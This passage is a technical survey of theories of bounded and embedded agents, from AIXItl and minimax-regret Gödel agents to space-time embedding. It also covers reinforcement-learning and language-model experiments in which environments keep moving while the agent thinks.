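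Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which earlier MIRI researchers designed. Its hypotheses include programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions even about programs that consult it. The worlds it considers can therefore contain agents as powerful as itself, and its own actions no longer fall outside its hypotheses. But reflective AIXI is still computationally unbounded, which they call a serious limitation, and this leaves unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

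*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses self-prediction for a different purpose. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can expect the other to make the same choice, which gives both a reason to cooperate. The HeatingUp game instead requires an agent to consider how much computation it uses before it acts.

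### Bounded rationality

Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded rationality, the study of how to decide well with limited time and computing power. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never needs to ration its thinking or use a calculator or scratchpad. Wyeth had tried to design a "meta-cognitive" AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a slower, limited reasoner, but gave up because AIXI's computing power seemed too great for the result to be interesting.

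AIXItl's computing power is finite, but the same objection applies to Hutter's standard for judging it, since true value does not account for computing time. AIXItl would have a reason to think less only if its value depended on how long it thought and it could stop before running every candidate. Wyeth suggests that studying approximations of AIXI may still lead to progress on bounded rationality. He separates bounded rationality from other problems of agents that are part of their world, such as an environment that corrupts the agent's code, which he thinks can arise even with unlimited computing power.

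## Theories in which agent and world share one clock

In Hutter's model, an agent's value depends on its actions but not on how long it takes to choose them. Several theories instead put the agent and the environment on a single clock, so that a fast agent and a slow one can earn different rewards with the same actions. This allows a direct comparison between AIXItl and a free-standing rival. It also means that no agent can be at least as good as every other in all environments, so these theories use weaker definitions of the best agent.

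### Two machines that step together

Zimmermann and colleagues replace Hutter's Turing machines with Moore machines, which are simple computers with a finite number of states. In every tick, a Moore machine reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines its next state from that symbol and its current state. A second table gives the output for each state. The agent's output in one tick is the environment's input in the next, and vice versa, so neither machine waits for the other.

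Every state has an output, so the agent acts even while thinking. Suppose two agents each drive a car and brake when a light turns red. One switches to a braking state immediately. The other first passes through twenty states of calculation, all with the output "drive on". Both agents would have the same policy in Hutter's model, but as Moore machines they produce different outputs for twenty ticks, which may be long enough for a collision. Finding the same action sooner therefore counts as an improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues add that one can now measure how an agent trades the quality of its actions against their speed, a trade-off that other frameworks cannot express.

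This framework measures an agent's complexity by its number of states. A bound on that number limits memory but not speed, since every machine makes one transition per tick. With enough states, an agent could store its response to every input sequence up to some length and would not need time to think about any of them. So thinking takes time in this framework only if the number of states is limited or large memories take longer to access.

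### The agent with the smallest worst-case loss

To compare agents, Zimmermann and colleagues choose a family of agents, a family of environments and a score S(A, E) for every agent A in every environment E. An agent's loss is the difference between its own score and the best score that any agent in the family achieves in the same environment:

L(A, E) = max S(B, E) over all agents B, minus S(A, E).

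A *Gödel agent* is an agent whose largest loss over all the environments is as small as possible. Decision theorists know this rule as minimax regret. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, which are self-improving programs, though Zimmermann and colleagues leave the exact relationship open. (Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Gödel Agent*, use the same name for an unrelated system based on language models.)

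Suppose there are three agents and two environments. The urgent world rewards quick answers, and the difficult world rewards thorough ones.

| Agent | Score in urgent world | Score in difficult world | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Careful | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The best scores are 10 and 9. The mixed agent is the Gödel agent because it is never more than 3 points behind the best agent in either world, though it is the best in neither. Unlike AIXItl's claims, these scores already include the effects of delay. But the best scores depend on which agents are in the family. Adding an agent that scored 20 in the urgent world would raise the mixed agent's largest loss to 13, even if the mixed agent behaved exactly as before.

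A Gödel agent always exists if there are finitely many agents and environments. One also exists with infinitely many environments if there are finitely many agents and the scores are bounded. With infinitely many agents, there may be no best one, because each could have a slightly smaller worst-case loss than the one before. For any margin ε, however, some agent's worst-case loss is within ε of the limit. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that counting the cost of additional states might guarantee a true Gödel agent in this case too. Their proofs don't show how to find a Gödel agent.

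One proposed bounded score is the probability of surviving forever. In one example, an insurance company starts with a capital of 1 and receives premiums at a rate of 0.2. Claims average 0.2 and arrive once every two units of time on average. The company has about a 96% chance of never running out of money. This score does not require choosing a lifetime m, which Hutter regarded as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. It also suits a shared clock, since a company can go bankrupt while it is still calculating.

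Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 500 random five-state environments, in which each state had a random score between 0 and 10. For each agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents and ran each one for 100 ticks in every environment. The smallest worst-case loss fell as agent size increased, but each additional state reduced it by less. These minimum losses were all between about 5.4 and 6 points, so even the best agents were far behind a specialist in at least one environment.

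The simulation could test only a tiny fraction of the larger agents. The agents read six symbols and write four, so two-state agents have 2^12·4^2 = 65,536 possible transition and output tables, while eight-state agents have about 10^48. The improvement may have levelled off partly because good large agents are hard to find by chance.

### Learning with a clock

A shared clock also changes what a computer can learn. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, considers every program that could have produced the data. It is uncomputable because the learner cannot tell whether a program that has not produced output for a while is slow or will never output another bit.

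Zimmermann and Cremers give the programs a time limit that grows with the data. After n bits, their learner runs every program of up to n bits. It discards programs that predicted a wrong bit and suspends those that exceed the time limit. A suspended program can come back later, but it loses half its weight each time. The limit has to grow fast enough for the program that produces the data, and no single computable limit is enough for all programs. The learner therefore bases its limits on functions that can be proved from its axioms to be computable for every input, so stronger axioms let it learn from slower worlds.

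This becomes much easier if the world keeps pace with the learner. Zimmermann and Cremers call a sequence *synchronous* if some program p produces it in a bounded average number of steps per bit. If G(n) is the number of steps p needs for the first n bits, then for some constant c and all large n, G(n) is less than c·n, which is less than n² once n is greater than c. A limit of n² steps is therefore eventually enough for every synchronous sequence, and even a very weak axiom system can prove that n² is computable.

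With the clock signals described earlier, every computable sequence becomes synchronous. The learner only has to work out whether another bit will arrive in the next tick, rather than whether one will ever arrive. Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that universal induction is computable in this setting.

However, the definition of synchrony limits the world's computing time but not the learner's. After n bits, the learner may have to run about 2^n programs for n² steps each. For 40 bits, this is about 1.8·10^15 steps, or 20 days on a computer that performs 10^9 steps per second, and each further bit more than doubles the time. A learner this slow would soon fall behind the world it is predicting. Zimmermann and Cremers leave efficiency to future research.

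### The best program within equal limits

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a definition that holds the agent to a time limit. It builds on Stuart Russell's concept of *bounded optimality*. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes what a machine can compute from what it can compute in time. For example, a chess program could in principle always find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but it would run out of time in every tournament game.

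Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program a given machine can run, rather than the best possible choice of actions. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess. That program is bounded optimal for this machine and task, though Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot yet identify it.

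Orseau and Ring combine this idea with the universal mixture. They consider all policies that use at most t computing steps per interaction and l bits of memory, including the program's own code. A policy that doesn't finish in time produces a default output. The best agent is

π\* = the policy with the highest V(π) among all policies within the limits t and l,

where V(π) is the policy's expected utility, averaged over all computable environments. A policy can also rewrite its own code from one interaction to the next, provided the new version stays within the same limits.

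This agent has the same time limit as its rivals, whereas AIXItl takes about 2^l times as long. If the t steps fit into one tick, all the policies face the same moving environment, W₁. In the echo game, the echo program would be credited with the reward it earns by answering in every tick. AIXItl wouldn't be in the class for the same l, because it keeps a work tape for each of its roughly 2^l candidates, which takes far more than l bits of memory.

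But Orseau and Ring do not give a procedure for finding π\*. They note that their definition is uncomputable, although the agent it picks out is computable. One could approximate each policy's value from below by running more and more environments. The leading policy would eventually be one of the best, or arbitrarily close to it, but one could not tell when this had happened. AIXItl, by contrast, is a completely specified algorithm, but it is slow because it has to compare its candidates again in every cycle.

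A designer could combine the two approaches. Before the agent starts, the designer would search all proofs up to some length for lower bounds on the reward each program within the limits would earn by itself, averaged over the mixture, and then install the program with the highest proved bound. That program would answer within t steps, and its average reward would be at least as high as any bound proved for a rival. Unlike Theorem 14, this guarantee is about reward. But a rival could still earn more if its quality were hard to prove, and the search would take about as long as AIXItl's setup.

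### When the environment computes the agent

Orseau and Ring's policies still run on a separate computer that the environment cannot access. Orseau and Ring remove this separation in two steps. In the first, which they call *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which can read or change them, but an outside device still runs the code and delivers the result immediately. In the second, *space-time embedding*, the environment also carries out the agent's computations.

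The time limit t then disappears from the definition, because the environment determines how much the agent can compute. The length limit l remains, but it applies only to the agent's initial program. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits that leads to the highest expected utility when the environment runs it.

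One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple local rules. The agent is a pattern in a small square of cells, and its goal is to preserve part of itself, its "heart". Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so if it starts 100 cells away, it arrives after 400. The agent's calculations run during those same generations, so if it needs 500 to work out how to escape, the glider arrives first.

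This framework also covers the HeatingUp game. The environment runs each program and produces the heat that results, so a program that cooperates without much calculation receives the reward it would actually earn. Orseau and Ring add that an agent could improve the hardware it runs on, and that AIXItl can neither predict nor control such effects. That claim is too strong for delay, since AIXItl can learn that ordering faster chips shortens its delay.

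Wyeth and Hutter think space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring concede their definition might be a step backward from Russell's definition for specialised AI, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations. It also requires a probability distribution for how the universe behaves, and they say we have very little insight into that distribution.

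An agent that applied the definition to its own improvement would face another difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that such an agent has to treat its future versions as part of the environment and establish that they will behave well. They study an agent that departs from a safe default only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor that reasons the same way, the agent would have to assume that whatever its own axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, consistent axioms cannot prove this about themselves.

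Simply adding the assumption leads to bad decisions. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have proved that someone will press it later. So it waits, as does every successor, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares offer partial solutions, such as giving each successor slightly weaker axioms, but an agent that starts with seven levels of axioms can rewrite itself only seven times. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids the problem because it selects the best initial program from outside, whether or not that program can reason about itself.

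*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops a model of the same kind. The environment simulates the agent within a finite region, and the researchers calculate what can affect that region over k steps. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its 8 neighbours, and its state two generations later depends on the 24 cells within two steps of it. So an agent that takes in information only once every k generations must account for a wider area as k grows. Lewandowski and colleagues measure how well an agent keeps adapting, instead of looking for one that outperforms all others. They conclude that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure.

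### Why no agent is best everywhere

Orseau and Ring show that when the environment contains the agent's code, no agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, one can design an environment that checks the code of the agent it contains and gives a reward of 0 in every step if the agent is π, and 1 in every step otherwise. In this environment, π does worse than an agent that does nothing, and it can never catch up.

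A similar argument works with nothing but a clock. It follows from the definitions of delay and moving environment. Take an agent that needs d ticks to answer its first percept, and a rival that needs fewer. Now consider a world that shows a green light and counts the ticks:

- If an action other than the default has arrived by tick d − 1, the world pays a reward of 1 in every tick from d onwards.
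- If not, it pays 0 forever.

The slower agent misses the deadline by one tick and earns nothing, while the rival earns the full reward. A program for this world needs only the number d and a few instructions, so the world is computable and belongs to the universal mixture. It follows that **no agent that is slower than some rival can be at least as good as that rival in every moving environment.** (If the agent's last output stays in force while it computes, the world can require a change of output instead.)

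With the numbers from the echo game, AIXItl answers after 2^30 ticks of one millisecond each, and the deadline falls one tick earlier. A program that always says "yes" would earn full reward and AIXItl would earn none, even if AIXItl also answered "yes". A deadline of one second would have the same effect, and such deadlines are far more common than worlds that inspect an agent's code.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a more general theorem that covers differences between actions. They consider two policies that choose different actions after some history that both can reach. They construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever after one policy's action and 0 forever after any other. They can construct such an environment to favour either policy, so neither policy does at least as well as the other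 in every environment. Every policy is therefore *Pareto optimal*, which means no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and considered this a necessary condition for an optimal agent. By the 2015 theorem, an agent that never does anything also meets this condition.

If the environment waits, this construction cannot distinguish a fast program from a slow one that always chooses the same actions, but it can if the programs and the environment share a clock. If we treat each tick as a cycle and silence as an action, the slow program is silent in a tick when the fast one answers, so their policies differ.

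The theorem also works in favour of slow agents. Russell and Subramanian mention the opposite of a deadline, a starter's pistol, before which an agent must not act. A world that disqualifies any agent that answers before tick d would reward AIXItl and not the echo program, so neither program is at least as good as the other in every environment. But a designer can easily make a fast program wait, whereas AIXItl cannot meet an earlier deadline without giving up part of its search.

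### What an agent can still be best at

Orseau and Ring's agent is best on average, though no agent is best in every environment. But when agent and world share a clock, the weights in the average also determine how much speed matters. If the urgent world in the earlier table has weight w and the difficult one has weight 1 − w, the quick agent has the highest average when w is above 0.4, the careful agent when w is below 0.3, and the mixed agent in between.

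The weights in the universal mixture depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, one can choose a universal mixture in which the policy's average is as close as one likes to the best possible. Their proof gives a large weight to a world that gives no more rewards once the agent departs from the policy. Even doing nothing can be almost optimal in this sense. They regard the reference machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

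An average over environments can also include ones that respond to the agent itself. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines environments that take the agent as an input, along with the history, and scores agents across them much as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does. Environments that reward or punish a particular agent then count towards the score, but no single one determines it.

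Minimising the worst-case loss, as a Gödel agent does, requires no weights over environments, but if the family of environments is too broad, the criterion no longer distinguishes between agents. Suppose one world gives a score of 1 only to agents that act in the first tick, another gives a score of 1 only to agents that don't, and the two look the same until then. Every deterministic agent scores 0 in one of them, while some other agent scores 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, every agent has the largest possible worst-case loss, so every agent is a Gödel agent. An agent that chose at random could reduce its expected loss to one half, but the agents here are Moore machines, which are deterministic.

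Among the optimality notions they examined, Leike and Hutter found only *weak asymptotic optimality* to be nontrivial, achievable and independent of the reference machine. It requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable tends to zero on average over time. AIXI does not meet this condition, but an agent with an added exploration component does. The condition helps little with deadlines, because once an agent has missed the deadline in the green-light world, the best attainable value is 0 and so is the gap. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection about traps in general, since an agent can satisfy the condition by entering a trap from which no agent could earn much.

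The remaining possibility is to guarantee superiority over a restricted class of rivals or environments. Russell and Subramanian do this for tasks whose deadline is unknown until a signal announces that it has arrived. Suppose an agent has three procedures for answering a question, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Their universal program runs the best choice for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and returns its best answer so far when the signal comes. In this example, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second procedure for both the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the 7-second procedure for the 8-second deadline. Together, these runs take 11 seconds.

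On a computer four times as fast, this takes 2.75 seconds, and the program has an answer of quality 0.7 before any program on the original computer could produce one. The factor of 4 is enough for every deadline. If a rival has an answer after τ seconds, the universal program needs to go only as far as the first power of two that is at least τ, which is less than 2τ. All the runs up to that point together take less than twice that power of two, so less than 4τ.

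In Russell and Subramanian's simulation of a mail-sorting machine, the universal program on the faster computer did better than the best program on the slower one at every average arrival rate they tested. The guarantee applies only to programs built from the given procedures, and it compares the universal program with those programs running on the slower computer. Russell and Subramanian would also accept a value larger than 4 for *k*, the factor by which the computer has to be faster, "unless *k* were enormous". For AIXItl to answer as quickly as the programs it is compared with, *k* would have to be about 2^l.

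## Reinforcement learning experiments in which the world does not wait

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the world waits for the agent, as it does in Hutter's model. The environment is in some state s, which contains everything that matters for what happens next. It moves to a new state and gives a reward only after the agent chooses an action a. Several research groups have removed this pause and measured how delays affect the scores of trained agents. They can do this because these agents, unlike AIXItl, are small enough to run.

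### One time step to choose

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent exactly one time step to choose an action. While the environment carries out action aₜ in state sₜ, the agent computes its next action, aₜ₊₁. It must base this choice on both sₜ and aₜ, because aₜ affects the state in which aₜ₊₁ will take effect. A driver deciding how to steer next, for example, needs to know the current position of the wheel.

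Ramstedt and Pal turned this into an ordinary waiting problem by adding the pending action a to the state s, so that the enlarged state is the pair (s, a). If the agent chooses a′ in this state, the environment moves from s to some s′ as it would under a, the agent receives the reward for a, and the new pair is (s′, a′). The choice of a′ doesn't affect the world until the following step. They proved that taking turns with this enlarged process is equivalent to acting in the original environment in real time. The construction serves the same purpose for a fixed delay as W_d, and AIXI's treatment of simultaneous moves uses the same idea. The delay is 2 because an answer takes effect in the second tick after the percept. No default action is needed, because the agent's previous action fills the tick in between.

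Despite the equivalence, Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm for tasks such as controlling simulated robots, did worse in the real-time versions of its environments. Ramstedt and Pal attribute this to the algorithm having to learn from data how a chosen action passes through the state, which the designer already knows. They built a version that uses this knowledge, and it did better than Soft Actor-Critic both with and without the pause.

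A fixed time step suits only an agent that needs about that long to choose an action. A slower agent has to split its computation into stages, and a faster one has to wait for the step to end before its action takes effect. Later work let the agent think for many steps, and work after that let it decide how many.

### Acting in every frame on old information

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, studied neural networks that are slow compared with their environment. When the agent has no action ready, the environment follows a default behaviour that the agent cannot change, such as standing still. They measured an agent's *regret*, which is the reward it misses compared with the best policy acting at every step, and proved that it has three parts:

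- The learning part is the loss while the agent is still exploring, which occurs even in a waiting environment.
- The inaction part comes from steps in which the default behaviour acts in place of the agent.
- The delay part arises because each action answers an old observation.

Suppose the environment takes 60 steps per second and the network needs a sixth of a second, or ten steps, per action. If the agent finishes computing one action before it starts on the next, it acts six times per second, and the default behaviour fills the other 54 steps. In the worst case, the inaction part keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps filled by default, however much the agent learns.

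Riemer and colleagues removed this part with *staggered inference*. Ten copies of the network run at once, each starting one step after the last. Every copy still needs ten steps, but one finishes at each step, so the agent has a new action every step. The number of copies needed grows only in proportion to the thinking time.

The delay part remains, because every action is still based on an observation ten steps old. Its size depends on how predictable the environment is. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, and let d be the number of steps the network needs. In the worst case, the loss per action is at least of the order of

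1 − p^d.

In a fully predictable environment, p is 1 and this quantity is zero, because an agent can work out where things will be when it acts. With d = 10, the quantity is about 0.10 when p is 0.99 and about 0.65 when p is 0.9.

The experiments fit this account. Riemer and colleagues ran Game Boy games at their normal speed of about 60 frames per second, with networks of one million to one billion parameters. In Tetris, no network that computed one action at a time did better than random play, but staggered networks scored far higher, even at the largest size. In the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, large staggered networks surpassed human performance, but they struggled to match it in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably.

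One can apply the same remedy to AIXItl on paper. Suppose 2^30 copies start a millisecond apart, with the same numbers as in the echo game. After the first 12.4 days, an answer arrives in every tick. All the answers can be right in the game with the advancing dial, where the digit is predictable, but only half are right in the echo game. The same hardware would be better used to run one candidate per processor, since that shortens the delay itself.

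### An agent that chooses how long to plan

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose its own delay. Three of their games are moving environments in which each tick is one frame.

The agent plans in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests actions and estimates how promising a position is. A search then checks these suggestions by running simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play to a new position and updates the search with the network's estimate of that position. Running the network alone takes about two milliseconds. More simulations generally lead to better actions but take longer.

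In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent can plan for 1, 2, 3 or 4 frames, with 32 simulations per frame. If it chooses three frames, the following happens:

1. The search starts from the current position.
2. In the first two frames, the network chooses the actions by itself, as a fast *reflex policy*.
3. In the third frame, the agent takes the action that the search found with its 96 simulations.

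The search simulates the reflex actions before it plans, so it plans for the position in which its action will take effect. This requires an exact simulator of the game. In every option the agent runs an average of 32 simulations per frame, so the options use the same amount of computation but allocate it differently.

A second, much smaller network, the chooser, picks the number of frames. It receives the game state and some of the planner's internal signals, and it learns from the game's rewards while the planner stays fixed. Muppidi and colleagues add no artificial penalty for thinking. Running the chooser also takes time, but one pass is so much quicker than a search that the delay is negligible.

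Two other games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, work like speed chess. The board waits, but each simulation uses one unit of the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the remaining moves. The options are 2, 8, 32 or 128 simulations per move in Hex and 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go.

The table compares the chooser with the best fixed budget in each game. The Hex and Go scores are results against other players, with 0.5 meaning an even record.

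| Game | What thinking costs | Best fixed budget | Its score | Chooser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Ghosts move | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | The piece falls | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | The snake keeps moving | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | Clock time | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | Clock time | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The chooser gains about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake and 65% in Tetris. The planner is the same throughout, so the gain comes from matching the budget to the situation.

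In Tetris, the chooser reacts within one frame when the board is nearly empty and almost any placement will do. On crowded boards, where a bad placement does more damage, it plans for two or four frames. Three frames is the best fixed budget, presumably because it is a compromise between the two kinds of board, but the chooser never plans for three. In Snake, it usually reacts at once, but plans for three frames when the snake has few safe ways to continue.

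Danger has the opposite effect in Pac-Man. The chooser picks a budget of one frame when a ghost is close, and four only when the nearest ghost is far away. Muppidi and colleagues' summary, that the agent plans deeply in dangerous or constrained states, fits Tetris and Snake but not Pac-Man. The best budget depends on how much a better action would gain and on what could happen before the agent takes it.

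### When longer thinking lowers the score

In a waiting environment, raising AIXItl's limits can never lower its claim after a given history. The Go results show that when there is a clock, a similar improvement in each decision can go along with a lower score. Without a clock, the average score against the other budgets rose from 0.31 with 16 simulations per move to 0.51 with 32, 0.70 with 64 and 0.78 with 96. With a clock, the best fixed budget was 64, not 96. A player with 300 units of time can search about 18 moves at 16 simulations each, but only three at 96, and must play the rest without searching.

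The rule for what happens at the deadline also affects which player does best. In Hex without a clock, a player with 128 simulations per move scored 0.69 against one with 32. It was also the strongest fixed player with a clock when the reflex policy could take over at the deadline. Muppidi and colleagues then tried a stricter rule, under which a player that runs out of time loses immediately. Under this rule, the chooser scored 0.89 on average against the player with 128 simulations and only 0.69 against the one with 32. Deeper search was now a disadvantage because the player using it often lost on time.

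In Snake, the shortest fixed budget performed best. Every budget used the same total computation per frame, so this result shows that concentrating the search on fewer actions that arrive later hurt performance. It does not show that more computation is harmful when it adds no delay.

A given planner does not always do better with a shorter delay. One trained Tetris planner, running 128 simulations per search, scored 61.8 at a delay of one frame, 85.0 at two, 73.2 at three and 69.0 at four. A faster agent can in principle imitate a slower one, so this planner evidently did not make the best use of its speed. But the corresponding Pac-Man scores drop from 3,235 to 925 and then rise to 2,579, so individual differences are weak evidence.

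### Two processors and a real clock

In training, the simulator accounts for thinking time by advancing the game a set number of frames. To test whether this matches a real delay, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining the agent. The game kept moving while search results travelled between the two processors. They tried Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake on three types of processor at 8 to 12 frames per second.

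At 9 frames per second, the scores were close to those in simulation. Each frame lasts 111 milliseconds at that speed, so a four-frame plan has 444 milliseconds. The fastest processor's searches took an average of 122 milliseconds. On the slowest processor, Tetris searches missed 0.05% of their deadlines at 8 frames per second and 51% at 12. The fastest processor missed fewer than 4% at 12 frames per second in each of the three games, so the agent can cope with a faster game if the hardware finishes its searches in time.

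### Learning to think too long

An agent trained in an environment that waits for it has no reason to learn to hurry. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with a simple learning agent that chose among five ways of thinking about a task, from quick and unreliable to slow and accurate. Each task had a deadline. They trained one copy of the agent with thinking time counted and another with thinking treated as instantaneous, then tested both with thinking time counted.

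The agent trained where thinking took no time chose the slowest and most accurate mode in 93.6% of the tests. It ran out of time in 79% and succeeded in 16%. The other agent chose the slowest mode in 21% of the tests, never ran out of time and succeeded in 47%. When thinking takes no time, always choosing the most accurate mode is the right policy, just as there is always a reason to raise AIXItl's time limit. The first agent had learned this policy in training, but thinking took time in the tests.

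### Language models against the clock

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can measure their thinking time in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests models on three games that advance after a fixed number of tokens and apply a default action if the model has not answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that reasoned at length scored 0.92 when each step of the game lasted 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. Wen and colleagues then added a second, faster model that acts in every step and can read the first model's unfinished reasoning. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 for the same change in step length.

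Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 short visual games that can run at normal speed, in slow motion, or with a pause while the model thinks. In one, the model has to enter a code by clicking keys that keep moving. The table shows the percentage of games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Speed of the game | Low effort | Highest effort |
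|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 9 |
| 64 times slower | 42 | 57 |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58 | 75 |

The additional reasoning adds 17 percentage points when the game waits and one when it does not. The games are the same in each row, so most of the failures at normal speed come from acting too late rather than from the difficulty of the task. A person who had never seen the games solved 9 of a sample of 20 at normal speed.

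When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed GPT-6 Astra to write and run code, its success rate at normal speed and highest effort rose from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found the moving keys in the image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. The model thought slowly about which program to run, and the program acted quickly. One of Soares's readers proposed the same arrangement for AIXItl, with each action being a complete program.

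More reasoning can also reduce success. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction. With the environment paused, higher reasoning effort helped all six models they compared. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58%. With a real clock running, the same increase in effort lowered its average over three runs from 18% to about 11%.

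Part of a model's delay on a real clock comes from the servers that run it, so Tang and colleagues also used a simulated clock on which every 64 tokens take one second. On this clock, higher effort lowered the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. The effect of more reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the clock. Speed alone was also not enough for success on a real clock, where OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at low effort took an average of 1.6 seconds per decision and completed about 15% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra at high effort took 4 seconds and completed about 43%.

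Training can correct some of this. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. One version learned in a game that waited for the model. They then tested it on a task it had not trained on. When the game advanced every 50 tokens, a car hit the frog in every attempt while the model was still reasoning. When the game advanced every 400 tokens, the model won about half of its attempts and never lost through a bad move.

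A second version learned with the game running. It received new observations in the middle of its reasoning, and the game sped up gradually during training. It won 69% of its attempts at 50 tokens per step. A model that was instead trained by cutting off its reasoning in time always acted before the next step, but won only 24% because its moves were often wrong.

### Good scores without a guarantee

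Muppidi and colleagues' chooser could always pick the same budget, so the best possible chooser is at least as good as the best fixed budget. But training is not guaranteed to find that chooser. In Hex with the strict time rule, their trained chooser scored 0.49 against the fixed player with 128 simulations when both had 5,700 units of time. The difference from an even score of 0.5 could be due to chance, but the result does not show dominance.

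The comparison also covers few rivals. The chooser has four budgets and one fixed planner, and each game has its own chooser. The planner needs an exact simulator, which nobody has for traffic or a conversation. Schneider and colleagues note a similar limit on their training method, since no one can slow down the physical world while an agent is still learning.

Riemer and colleagues prove a lower bound on a slow agent's worst-case loss, which does not guarantee that any particular agent will do well. None of these experiments comes with a worst-case guarantee like the one Russell and Subramanian proved for their universal program, let alone one that covers every policy. For example, if the first frame of a game required a move that 32 simulations cannot find, the chooser would fail where a rival with that move built in would succeed.
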